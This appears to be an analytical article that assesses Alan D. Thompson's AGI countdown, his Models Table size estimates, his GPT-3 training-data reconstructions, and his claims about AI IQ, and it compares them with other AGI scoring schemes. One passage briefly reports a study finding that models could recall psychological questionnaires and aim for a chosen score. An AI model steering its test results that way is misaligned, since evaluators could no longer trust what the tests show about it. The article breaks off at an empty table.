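# Alan D. Thompson's countdown to AGI and his claims that AGI is near

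## Who Alan D. Thompson is and what he publishes

Alan D. Thompson is an Australian artificial intelligence consultant who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai and a newsletter called The Memo. He is best known for his "conservative countdown to AGI", a percentage for how far AI has come towards general human abilities. He has kept it since 2020, and in November 2026 it stood at 99%. He also maintains a large public table of language models and has written a series of papers on the text used to train them. This data work is easier to check than the countdown, because companies sometimes publish figures he has already guessed.

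Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but broadly means an AI system with the general abilities of a human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means a system that goes well beyond those abilities. By Thompson's own definitions, AGI must match the average human and have a physical body, and ASI must match an expert human in practically any field.

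### From gifted children to GPT-3

OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, a speaker page from a business programme of Australia's Northern Territory government, lists a Bachelor of Science in computer science, AI and psychology from Edith Cowan University (2004), studies in gifted education at Flinders University (2017) and a doctorate "from Emerson, 2021". Before 2020 he worked mainly with gifted children. He coordinated the gifted families programme of Australian Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, and then chaired Mensa International's gifted families committee for two terms. His shorter biographies sometimes abbreviate this role. The author's note in Thompson's *What's in my AI?* (2022) calls him "chairman for Mensa International", which would be a more senior position.

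In May 2020 the *Journal of Australian Mensa* published Thompson's article "The new irrelevance of intelligence". He left Mensa that year and returned to AI, which he had first dabbled in with a home-made chatbot in 1991. According to a press release for the conference version of the article, *AI fire alarm* (2021), being born clever will no longer matter much once AI is joined to human minds. Thompson added that AI was already smarter than his prodigy clients.

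The dates in his account of the switch conflict. Thompson (2022) wrote in *The sky is bigger than we imagine* that he left Mensa in 2020 and that a live conversation with "Leta AI", his GPT-3 character, had "sealed the deal". But he dates the first Leta conversation to 8 April 2021. He has probably confused two memories.

### Leta AI

Leta appears in 67 videos as a woman with an Australian accent who chats with Thompson on screen. He named her after Leta Hollingworth, an early researcher of gifted children. GPT-3 produced only text, so he put the videos together by hand. *The GPT-3 Leta video series* explains that he first held the conversation in a text window, then pasted the answers into Synthesia, a service that animates the likeness of a real actor. He waited about five minutes for every thirty seconds of speech. Finally, he filmed himself asking the questions again and reacting to the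 clips. He calls his reactions genuine, though he had already had the same conversation in writing.

The instructions given to GPT-3 also shaped Leta's personality. Up to episode 36, according to *Leta AI Series Archive* (Thompson, 2021), Thompson used Emerson, a commercial chatbot that added its own hidden instructions and an image recogniser to GPT-3. After that he wrote the instructions himself. They introduce Leta as "helpful, cheeky, clever, and articulate" and credit her with "the sum of all knowledge". GPT-3 continues whatever text it is given, so an opening that describes a brilliant character leads it to write brilliant-sounding lines. A good deal of Leta's charm and all of her confidence therefore came from the instructions.

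Thompson also re-asked perhaps one question in ten, and says there was "a bit of 'cherry picking'". From episode 37, he showed a recording of the text conversation at the end of each video as proof.

Thompson left one failure in the series. In episode 4, he tried an item from the 1905 Binet-Simon intelligence test in which the examiner names a time, such as twenty past six, and asks what the time would be if the clock's two hands changed places. Thompson didn't name a time. Leta answered that the time would be the same as now, then that the hands would run in reverse, and he moved on. Afterwards he blamed his phrasing and called her answer "excellent". He has a point about the phrasing, but the test measured little because he left out half the question and then praised a wrong answer.

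The videos showed, a year and a half before ChatGPT, that a well-prompted language model could keep up a fluent conversation on almost any subject. The finished films did not show how often the model was right, that it could not see, or that it could take in only about 1,430 words at a time. Thompson's written notes are more sober. He tells readers to think of GPT-3 as one of the "very, very good text predictors", though on the same page he says it beats some people with an IQ of 150 on "relevant subtests".

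### The newsletter and the half-yearly reports

Most of Thompson's current work appears in The Memo, a Substack newsletter with free and paid editions. Thompson (2025), in *Technical highlights*, puts the price at US$70 a month. He counts more than 10,000 recipients. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists "hundreds of paid subscribers" and 169 issues as of May 2026 in its entry *The Memo by LifeArchitect.ai*. The recipient and subscriber counts can both be true if most people read the free edition.

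Twice a year he also publishes a retrospective whose title begins "The sky is". The first, at the end of 2021, was *The sky is on fire*; the tenth, in mid-2026, was *The sky is massive*. Each one reviews the previous months' models for general readers, in a cheerful tone.

The mid-2022 report is typical of Thompson's work. It centres on an explanation of scaling, the practice of making models better by making them bigger and training them on more text, which he compares to a child prodigy getting through books. He starts from DeepMind's finding that a model's training tokens should grow in step with its parameters, at roughly 20 to 1, and converts the tokens into books of 500 kilobytes each. A model of 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 terabytes, and one of a trillion parameters needs 66.6 million books. He extends the calculation to 500 trillion parameters, his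 figure for the synapses in a human brain, which would take 33 billion books, more than 250 times as many as have ever existed. The arithmetic is right, but Thompson's own later records show that laboratories did not scale their models this way. The largest model in his table as of mid-2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at an estimated 10 trillion parameters, and one very small model had trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter.

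### The Models Table

Thompson's *Models Table* covers more than 800 language models. Each row names the model and its developer and gives the month of announcement, links to the paper and to a place to try the model, and a colour for whether the public can use it. Then come the numbers:

- total parameters, and total tokens of training text, with repeated passes over the same text counted again;
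- the ratio of tokens to parameters;
- scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), all of them question-and-answer tests of knowledge and reasoning;
- the "ALScore", Thompson's own rating of a model's power.

He calls the ALScore "quick and dirty". With parameters and tokens both in billions, the formula is

ALScore = √(parameters × tokens) ÷ 300

and a score of 1 meant a powerful model in mid-2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1,600 billion parameters and 33,000 billion training tokens, comes out at about 24. How well the model does on any task plays no part in this. The formula also counts every parameter, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a fraction of the model for each token. If one counts only the 49 billion parameters at work at a time, the score drops to about 4.

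Many of the sizes are guesses, because laboratories have mostly stopped publishing the real figures, a change Thompson (2026) dates to around 2023. In the table, ordinary type marks numbers that the developer disclosed or that are otherwise on the public record, and italics mark his estimates. When he writes 2 trillion in italics, he means anything from 1 to 3 trillion, and possibly 4.

He combines several kinds of evidence to reach an estimate. The price per token is a clue to how much computing each answer takes. A jump in benchmark scores between two generations of a model suggests a jump in size. A company's chips limit what it can train, and its chips and customers together limit what it can serve. He compares the result with open models of known size. He also uses rumours, news reports and private conversations with laboratories, which sometimes settle an entry outright but nobody else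 can check. Epoch AI, a research group with a comparable database, publishes supporting evidence and a confidence rating with its records. Thompson also grades his confidence, but only in the paid edition, Models Table Pro.

Elon Musk's company xAI provides the best test of the estimates, since the true sizes of three of its Grok models later came out.

| Model | Thompson's estimate | Size made public later |
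|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 600 billion (August 2024), then 400 billion | 269.5 billion |
| Grok-3 | 3 trillion (February 2025) | 3 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 3 trillion (July 2025) | 3 trillion |

In November 2025, Musk said in an interview that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were both "based on a 3 trillion parameter model". Thompson presents this as confirming two of his estimates and as the clearest test of his method. It is a good result, but it amounts to one correct estimate, because his stated reason for the Grok-4 figure was that xAI had described Grok-4 as further training on top of Grok-3.

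Grok-2 is missing from that discussion. In August 2024, Thompson's page *Grok* (2024) put it at about 600 billion parameters. xAI released the model for download in August 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. The repository entry for xAI's *Grok 2* lists 269.5 billion parameters, which fits the download size of roughly 500 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Thompson's first estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 2.2, just outside his own generous margin. His revised estimate of 400 billion, still in the table well into 2026, was too high by a factor of 1.5, which is within that margin.

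The sizes of most closed models have not been confirmed, so Thompson's figures can only be compared with other people's estimates. In April 2026 Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published a method for inferring a model's size from how many facts it can recall, calibrated on 89 models of known size. Thompson sets four of Li's results beside his own and finds them close. For Claude Opus 4.6, he has 5 trillion parameters and Li has 5.3 trillion. But he also reprints Li's full list, which includes larger disagreements. Li estimates 3.5 trillion for OpenAI's o1, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Thompson estimates 200 billion, and cites in support an Epoch AI researcher who had arrived at the same figure. His estimates for o3 and GPT-4.1 also fall below Li's intervals. Thompson answers that Li measures stored knowledge, which need not follow the raw parameter count. That may well be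 so, but it would also make the four close results weaker evidence for Thompson's estimates.

The italic numbers in his table can be very uncertain. For GPT-5, the table lists 3 trillion, while his page *GPT-5* gives a tenfold range, "~300B–3T".

### What is in the training data

*What's in my AI?* covers the text used to train language models. Thompson complained in March 2022 that developers had become vague about this text, and he set out to reconstruct it for models from GPT-1 to DeepMind's Gopher.

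GPT-3 is the best example of the method. OpenAI named five sources of training data and gave the number of tokens in each, 499 billion in all. It gave a size in gigabytes for only one, and did not identify two book collections it called Books1 and Books2. Thompson supplied the missing sizes and identities.

| Source | Tokens (disclosed) | Size | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 410 billion | 570 GB | OpenAI's figure |
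| WebText2, pages that Reddit users linked to | 19 billion | 50 GB | GPT-2's version plus 25% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 21 GB | Match with Project Gutenberg |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 101 GB | Match with Bibliotik |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 11.4 GB | Subtraction |
| Total | 499 billion | 753 GB | |

Thompson calculated the Wikipedia figure by subtraction. The paper on another model, RoBERTa, gives a combined size of 16 GB for Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a set of free e-books. Other people's reconstructions of BookCorpus came to 4.6 GB, which leaves 11.4 GB for Wikipedia. For WebText2, he took the 40 GB that OpenAI had reported for GPT-2 and assumed that another year of links would add a quarter.

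The source of the book data is harder to identify. Thompson first rules out BookCorpus as the source of Books1, because its 985 million words make about 1.3 billion tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, and Books1 has 12 billion. He also rules out the pirate libraries LibGen and Sci-Hub because they are much too large. He then proposes a research edition of Project Gutenberg, the free library of old books. That edition is 21 GB and has a little over 3 billion words, which he equates with "about 12B" tokens. At the 1.3 tokens per word he used for BookCorpus, it would have about 4 billion tokens.

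This possible slip also affects his estimate for Books2. His candidate is a 101 GB collection from Bibliotik, an e-book sharing site. At the rate measured for that collection, it contains only 25 billion tokens, less than half of the 55 billion he needs. He instead applies the rate from his Gutenberg match, 1.75 bytes per token, and gets close to 55 billion. But that rate comes from dividing 21 GB by the doubtful 12 billion tokens. With 4 billion instead, the same method gives Bibliotik only about 19 billion tokens, and neither match works. OpenAI's own figures for Common Crawl imply about 1.4 bytes per token, so an unusual ratio alone proves nothing, and Thompson says only that each match is "possible".

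None of this affects the total much, because OpenAI is the source for the token counts and for three quarters of the 753 GB. The paper gives a usable rough estimate of how much text GPT-3 had to learn from, but its account of whose books OpenAI used is a hypothesis with a weak step in its reasoning.

The finer breakdowns need similar care. To estimate how much of Wikipedia is biography, Thompson uses a sample of 1,001 articles, of which 27.8% are biographies, and assigns biography the same share of the tokens, as if all articles were equally long. "Biography" then comes first in his ranking of all the training data for such models. The summary for MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, puts the 228 billion tokens of web pages in the column for journals.

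Thompson had far less information for his later papers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* (Thompson, 2024) appeared a year before GPT-5. Without token counts from OpenAI, he started with the company's known partnerships, with news publishers and others, and inferred what OpenAI would use from what it could get. He estimated more than 27 datasets, totaling 70 trillion tokens after cleaning. He finished the draft in a single night and has since raised his estimate to about 114 trillion tokens.

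Even less information was available about Grok's training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records no information from the company on how it acquires its data. In *What's in Grok?*, Thompson (2025) therefore relies partly on the backgrounds of xAI's staff. He counts a Wikipedia dataset that DeepMind had used as a candidate because former DeepMind staff at xAI could rebuild it. The sizes of the datasets are on record, but he chose which ones to include and gave them a quality rating that he calls "subjective". In 2022 he was working out the contents of named datasets whose sizes he knew, and by 2025 he was guessing which datasets had been used. The full versions of both later papers are only for paying subscribers, which makes his working harder to check than it was for GPT-3.

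### Who uses the work

Thompson emphasizes the institutions that cite him. According to his list, Apple in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025 cited his analysis of frontier models, a 2024 G7 document cited his analysis of the GPT-5 dataset, and a 2023 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) cited his illustrated overview of ChatGPT. In The Memo's *What's in Grok?* (2025), he writes that researchers at Apple and Microsoft used his work for "model details". By his own account, then, the institutions used his work for data and explanation, and the countdown is not among the works cited.

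This is respectable use, and it makes the italics more important. Thompson says Apple used him as its main source for model sizes in September 2024. A few weeks earlier, his site had listed Grok-2 at more than double its real size.

His publicity also exaggerates the list in places. OBM says his work was featured in "the US Government's economic research report on AI", by which it appears to mean the NBER paper, but the NBER is a private non-profit organisation. For the G7 document, Thompson names the heads of government who were to receive it, from Joe Biden to Giorgia Meloni, which makes a citation in the report sound like a briefing to them. In his own 2025 list, he claims newsletter readers at the majority of Fortune 500 companies, but OBM says on its page that he advises the majority of them.

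## How the countdown to AGI is scored

The countdown is a table of dated entries on one web page, Thompson's *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026). When Thompson thinks an event has brought AGI closer, he adds a line with the month, a short description, some links and the countdown's current percentage. Many entries repeat the previous percentage, and he labels others "INFO" and gives them no number. He has never published a formula or a set of weights, so nobody else could reproduce his figures from the same events.

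The log is also the only dependable record of the figure. The page shows a percentage at the top, but stored copies capture it badly. The March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* shows 63% there, although the log had reached 92%. Thompson sometimes edits old entries. He amended his verdict on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and settled on a rise of one point. An entry on a smell sensor, dated December 2024, is missing from the March 2025 copy but appears in the November 2026 one. The percentages up to March 2025 are the same in both copies.

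### The median human and the robot body

Thompson defines AGI as "a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human". He describes this person as a 30-year-old woman from India, perhaps a product manager, who speaks two languages and will read 700 books in her lifetime. She has an IQ of about 100 and would score about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and put together IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house. The composite is odd, since few Indian women take the SAT, but it gives Thompson a list of 15 abilities that he can mark as achieved or not for each year.

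Further down, he gives a different standard, that AGI must understand the world as well as "any human, in practically every field", or in his short version be "as good or better than a human in every aspect". Read literally, this is far harder than matching the median human, and even harder than meeting his own definition of superintelligence, which only requires matching an expert. He may mean "any human" loosely, and he mostly scores against the median. But a reader who takes the short version literally will greatly overestimate what 99% means.

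Both versions require a body. Thompson calls this "slightly stricter" than usual and accepts that some approaches to AGI leave robots out. One reader objected, citing Stephen Hawking, the physicist who lost almost all movement to motor neurone disease. The reader argued that Hawking's paralysis did not affect his intelligence and that curing it would not have made him smarter. By the same reasoning, putting GPT-4 in a robot would make it more useful but not smarter.

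Thompson replied that intelligence may include the ability to deal with new situations, some of which are physical. He added that Hawking had more than twenty years of normal movement and sensation before the disease took hold, and might not have made his discoveries without them. He also said that the major IQ tests for children have them handle blocks, toys and other objects.

His point about Hawking's youth is the best of these, but it suggests only that a mind may need a body to develop, and leaves open whether it needs one afterwards. Hawking himself would have failed the coffee test by the time he did much of his famous work. A child with a broken wrist may do badly with the blocks, but no psychologist would conclude that the child had become less intelligent. The reader seems to be right about intelligence, but Thompson can still reasonably define AGI as something that does what people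 do, including physical work. This makes his countdown stricter than most definitions of AGI.

### From 30% to 99%

Thompson assigns up to 10% to early research on neural networks and computing, and puts the countdown at 20% in 2017 for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The next entry is GPT-3, at 30%. The only support he gives for this entry is a remark by Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, who thought GPT-3 was already AGI.

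| Date | Countdown | Entry | Points per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 | |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato, a DeepMind model that chats, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a robot arm | 0.5 |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 | 0.9 |
| September 2024 | 81% | o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering | 1.8 |
| December 2024 | 88% | o3, its successor | 2.3 |
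| September 2026 | 99% | Latest rise | 0.5 |

The countdown rose by 40 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o3, but by only 11 in the following 21 months. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 100% in mid-2025. Some slowing was inevitable because the countdown can't exceed 100%, but Thompson also changed what he awarded points for. He gave eight of the ten points between 88% and 98% for robots. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with excellent exam scores, he added no points, explaining that he was waiting for more "average human-like capabilities".

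That is a sensible rule for a countdown to the median human, but the figure would have been much lower in 2024 if he had applied it from the start. In December 2023, he raised the countdown from 56% to 61% for Google's Gemini Ultra. The main reason he cites is its score of 90.04% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In the same entry, he labels the average human score of 34.5% "AGI" and the expert score of 89.8% "ASI". By his own labels, Gemini's score was progress towards superintelligence, since GPT-4 had already far surpassed the average person with 86.4%. He also credits Gemini with handling images, audio and video, which fits the definition better. The four points he added for o3 have the same problem, because he justifies them with results in competitive programming, doctoral-level science and research mathematics, none of which the median human can do at all.

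The size of the steps is also hard to explain. Gato earned eight points in 2022, more than GPT-4 did. Silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad earned one point in 2024, and gold-medal performance earned none a year later. In January 2026 the countdown went from 96% to 97% when Google and Boston Dynamics announced that they aimed to put Google's models into the Atlas robot, although the announcement came with no new ability. A month later Unitree reported that its robots were working in its own factory, but the countdown stayed at 97%.

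### The countdown against its own milestones

Thompson did commit to three milestones. At around 50%, models should be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, a language model should be running an autonomous robot that can move and handle things. At around 80%, a machine should pass the coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak by walking into an unfamiliar house, finding what it needs and making a cup of coffee.

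| Milestone | When the countdown passed it | Entry that took it past |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, about 50% | June 2023 | A Harvard method for nudging a model's internal activity towards true answers |
| Robot body, about 60% | December 2023 | Gemini Ultra |
| Coffee test, about 80% | September 2024 | o1 |

Only the Harvard method is related to its milestone, and it was a research technique, far from a truthful product. In March 2023 Thompson wrote that the countdown "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". Nine months later he raised it to 61% for a model without a body. By then he had logged several robots connected to language models, including Boston Dynamics' robot dog with ChatGPT. He could have declared the milestone met on that basis, but he gave the points for other developments instead.

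Thompson's records of the coffee test contradict each other. In January 2024 he logged a coffee-making robot from the company Figure, with no change to the countdown. In September 2024, an INFO entry described videos of NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X. According to Thompson, NEO had walked into a strange house, "navigate[d] available tools(?)" (the question mark is his) and made filter coffee from scratch, which he called "the Woz AGI test". He left the countdown unchanged for this entry too, but raised it past 80% the same month for o1. Yet in the table of 15 abilities, he marks coffee-making as unmet in 2025. If the table is right, the countdown passed 90% before any machine passed the test he had set for 80%. The table is more believable than the September entry, since it requires a robot that is autonomous and not pre-programmed, and a company's promotional video is poor evidence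 of that.

Truthfulness and furniture assembly also have crosses for 2025. With three of the 15 abilities missing, a simple count gives at most 80%, but the log rose from 88% to 96% that year. Thompson could weight the abilities unequally, but to reach those figures he would have to give these three very little weight, and two of them are among his own milestones.

In February 2025 he also wrote that the countdown would reach 100% "as soon as" multimodal models and humanoid bodies came together. The next month Google DeepMind showed Gemini running a humanoid made by Apptronik, and he added one point for it. By September 2026 he wanted better dexterity, a sense of touch and the ability to keep learning after training. These demands are reasonable, and they made 100% harder to reach, which someone simply trying to get there would be unlikely to do.

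### Truthfulness and the last 1%

The truthfulness milestone stayed open in the table long after the countdown passed 50%. In February 2025, when the countdown stood at 90%, Thompson logged a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5 on a test that tries to provoke invented facts about people. He considered this an improvement on GPT-4o's 30%. In October 2026, he ruled that models had met the standard after comparing their errors with human lying.

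This comparison with how often people lie doesn't fit the standard in his table, "without confabulation or hallucination", because those terms mean sincerely producing things that are false. Someone who lies about their age knows their real age, but a model that invents a court case has no correct answer to withhold, and the user gets no warning. A better test would measure error by putting the same questions to models and ordinary people, letting both say "I don't know", and counting the confident wrong answers. The models might well win, because people misremember a great deal and the median human knows little about most subjects.

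Thompson is holding back the last 1% until a robot can assemble furniture, and he has been fairly strict about this. In July 2026 he picked out the movements that assembly needs from the results for Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's newest robot model. The robots inserted parts precisely in 89.6% of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 45.7%. They unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36%. He concluded that the test "remains open".

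These numbers also show that a percentage point means little at this end of the scale. Assembling a flat-pack bookcase takes many steps in a row. If a robot gets each insertion right 89.6% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes ten in a row about one time in three. At 36% per screw, it completes five in a row about once in 165 attempts. Recovering from mistakes helps a lot, and robots improved quickly during 2026. Still, Thompson has given this whole problem one percentage point, the same as he gave the announcement about Atlas. He also hasn't said how often a robot must succeed, or with how much furniture, so he will again have to use his own judgment to decide when the countdown ends.

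### A rival score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a percentage and shows the scores that make it up. It defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each one 10 points, splits them into narrower skills with their own points, and describes tasks for each skill. A grader tries the tasks on a model and adds up the points.

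| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, the figure Thompson quotes. His countdown stood at 95% at the time. Within days, he published a response with four objections.

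He first objects that the target is wrong, because AGI "has always been about median capabilities" and the paper sets the bar at an expert. He is partly right. Hendrycks and colleagues concede in their limitations that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is well above the median. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the paper, for later adopting requirements that look more like superintelligence. But "always" is wrong. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, DeepMind's well-known levels of AGI compare machines with *skilled* people, and "competent AGI" has to match the 50th percentile of those. GPT-5 would have fallen short of a median bar too, because it got zero for long-term memory storage, where the tasks include things the median human can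 do, such as recalling a grocery list or an address mentioned earlier in the day.

His case against CHC draws on his background in gifted education. He calls the theory "highly controversial" and quotes a 2019 call for the "annulment of this arranged but unhappy marriage" between its parts. He adds that Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of CHC and a co-author of the paper, considers general intelligence a statistical artifact. CHC is indeed controversial, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves refer readers to two of the critical papers. It is also the mainstream view. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls it the dominant empirical model of human intelligence. The dispute about general intelligence matters little here because the score adds up ten separate abilities without estimating a general factor behind them. A critic of CHC might group the abilities differently,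 but GPT-5 would still fail to remember new information.

Thompson calls the paper's omission of embodiment "a fundamental misunderstanding". The paper leaves out physical skills on purpose, to measure "the capabilities of the mind", and uses another term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can also do physical work. Thompson's own page describes embodiment as his stricter addition, so the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. The omission also can't explain why the paper's score is so much lower than his, because robots lagged well behind chatbots in 2025 and leaving out physical skills should have raised GPT-5's score.

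His last and weakest objection is that the paper's authors are biased, in particular "a long-time AI critic from NYU", meaning Marcus. The paper has 33 authors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Thompson doesn't point to any task they graded unfairly.

He had a better one in his own log, an April 2025 entry on OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would draw on past conversations, though it "doesn't retain every detail". A grader could reasonably have given that more than zero for storage. The method leaves plenty of room for such disputes, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may reach different totals and that other weights would be defensible.

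Other researchers have mostly attacked the way the paper adds up its points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should earn nine points for being fast. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

where the s are the ten ability scores. At p = 1 this is the normal average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. Fourati takes the mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, and GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The exact numbers depend on a technical choice. A zero would wipe out the result for every p at or below 0, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. At p = 0 GPT-5 scores 16%, but it would score nearly 40% if he had replaced its zero for memory with 1%.

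The criticism applies at least as much to Thompson, who raised the countdown past 80% on the basis of exam results and mathematics while truthfulness and the coffee test were unmet. He and Hendrycks and colleagues agreed on much of the evidence in 2025. They gave GPT-5 no points for avoiding hallucinations, and he marked truthfulness as unmet. They also gave it no points for storing new memories, and a year later he still listed learning after training as unfinished. The 38-point gap between their 57% and his 95% comes largely from how much weight they give these failures.

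### Outside checks

Hardly any named researchers have criticised Thompson's scoring in print. The most developed objection to the countdown is the anonymous reader's point about Hawking, which concerns the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention the countdown in their survey of related work. This may be because a score without a method gives other researchers little to test.

The nearest thing to an outside check is the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*. The society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, published it on 10 September 2026, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test, and notes that none is generally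 accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The benchmark's makers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Thompson was also cautious about Astra and left the countdown unchanged.

Thompson and the society disagree, however, about whether abilities from different systems can be counted together. OpenAI had just announced a proof of a famous mathematical problem, and the society pointed out that a different, stronger model had produced it. It warned that an ability several systems show between them does not necessarily belong to any one of them. Thompson does combine systems. In his log he counts chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, robots from Figure, 1X and Google, and research prototypes that are not for sale. But he defines AGI as "a machine", and no machine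 in the log has all the abilities he has ticked.

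## His claims that AGI and superintelligence have arrived, and how they have fared

Thompson has announced several times that AI had already reached a stage that, according to his own countdown, was still in the future. He first did so in September 2021, when the countdown stood at 31%. In a press release, *AI is outperforming humans in both IQ and creativity in 2021* (2021), he said that AI was already smarter than genius-level adults and that the latest language models were "aligned with the concept of superintelligence".

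### IQ and creativity

His evidence for intelligence was that GPT-3 scored 40% higher than the average person on trivia and 15% higher than the average college applicant on SAT questions. Thompson's *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* (2021) gives the trivia scores as 73% for GPT-3 and 52% for people, a lead of 21 percentage points. Another model, J1, beat people by only about three points. Trivia rewards wide reading, and GPT-3 had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Neither result came from an IQ test. Thompson notes on the same page that nearly all popular IQ tests need a candidate who can see, hear and handle things, which ruled out a text-only model.

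His evidence for creativity was weaker. He noted that one public model wrote almost as much as all of Twitter's users, but that measures volume, not creativity. He also searched the web for a sentence in which Leta contrasted intelligence with communication, and found no earlier use. *Integrated AI*, his paper from the same year, recommends this kind of search as a test of uniqueness. But most sentences of that length are new, whether or not they are creative.

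Researchers later tested the claim properly, comparing nine AI systems with over 100,000 people on a test of verbal creativity. GPT-4 beat the average person but scored well below highly creative people, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. It also repeated itself more than people did. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's answers, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4%. So Thompson's claim came true for a later model when compared with average people on one test.

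From 2023, Thompson could cite scores from actual IQ tests. David Rozado, a professor, gave ChatGPT a verbal test on which it scored 147, and GPT-4 later scored 152. Eka Roivainen, a clinical psychologist, used the Wechsler adult test and measured ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes Roivainen copying the questions straight into the chatbot. By 2025 Thompson was putting the leading models' IQs at 195 or more, though he names no test on which any of them scored that high.

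An IQ score ranks a person against a sample of other people. On the usual scale, a score of 195 is 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or about one person in eight billion, so there is nobody to calibrate it against. Thompson himself lists five problems with the figure, including that IQ scales become unreliable above about 155, but says he publishes it anyway because the public should know what is happening.

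Even the lower scores may not mean what they would for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may well produce a number. They argue that a test has to pass a check called measurement invariance before anyone can compare two groups with it:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ the hidden trait, y a level of that trait and g the group. The equation requires two test-takers with the same level of the trait to have the same chance of giving any set of answers, whichever group they belong to. People with large vocabularies tend to reason well, which is why vocabulary is a useful item in an IQ test. A model trained on dictionaries could have a large vocabulary without being able to reason well.

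The model may also have seen the test itself in training. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) warns that this can inflate scores. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the items and the scoring, and could aim for a chosen score. The study did not cover IQ tests, but they have the same problem. In *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, Thompson (2024) accepts that leaked questions affect his numbers and allows a margin of about 5% either way, although leaks mostly push scores up.

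The same page contains a formula that shows how badly such conversions travel. With help from OpenAI's models, Thompson estimated a score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

HLE = (GPQA − 35) ÷ 5

A perfect GPQA score therefore predicts 13% on HLE. GPT-5.2 scored 50% in December 2025. Thompson says he had only ten data points, and here he underestimated the pace of progress.

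Sühr and colleagues do accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal something about what models can do. ChatGPT answered verbal IQ questions as well as very able people do, which was remarkable in early 2023. Others still rank models on the IQ scale. In 2026, VentureBeat reported on AI IQ, a site that ranks current models this way, and on the divided reception it got.

### The roadmap to 2026

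In *Roadmap*, Thompson (2022) says that he avoids specific predictions, then invites readers to treat the paper as "a 48-month view from 2022 to 2026". That period ended in July 2026. His own records are a convenient way to check that view. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists 50 events that he expects superintelligence to bring about, and the attached log of progress covers most of what *Roadmap* covers.

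| Expected in July 2022 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
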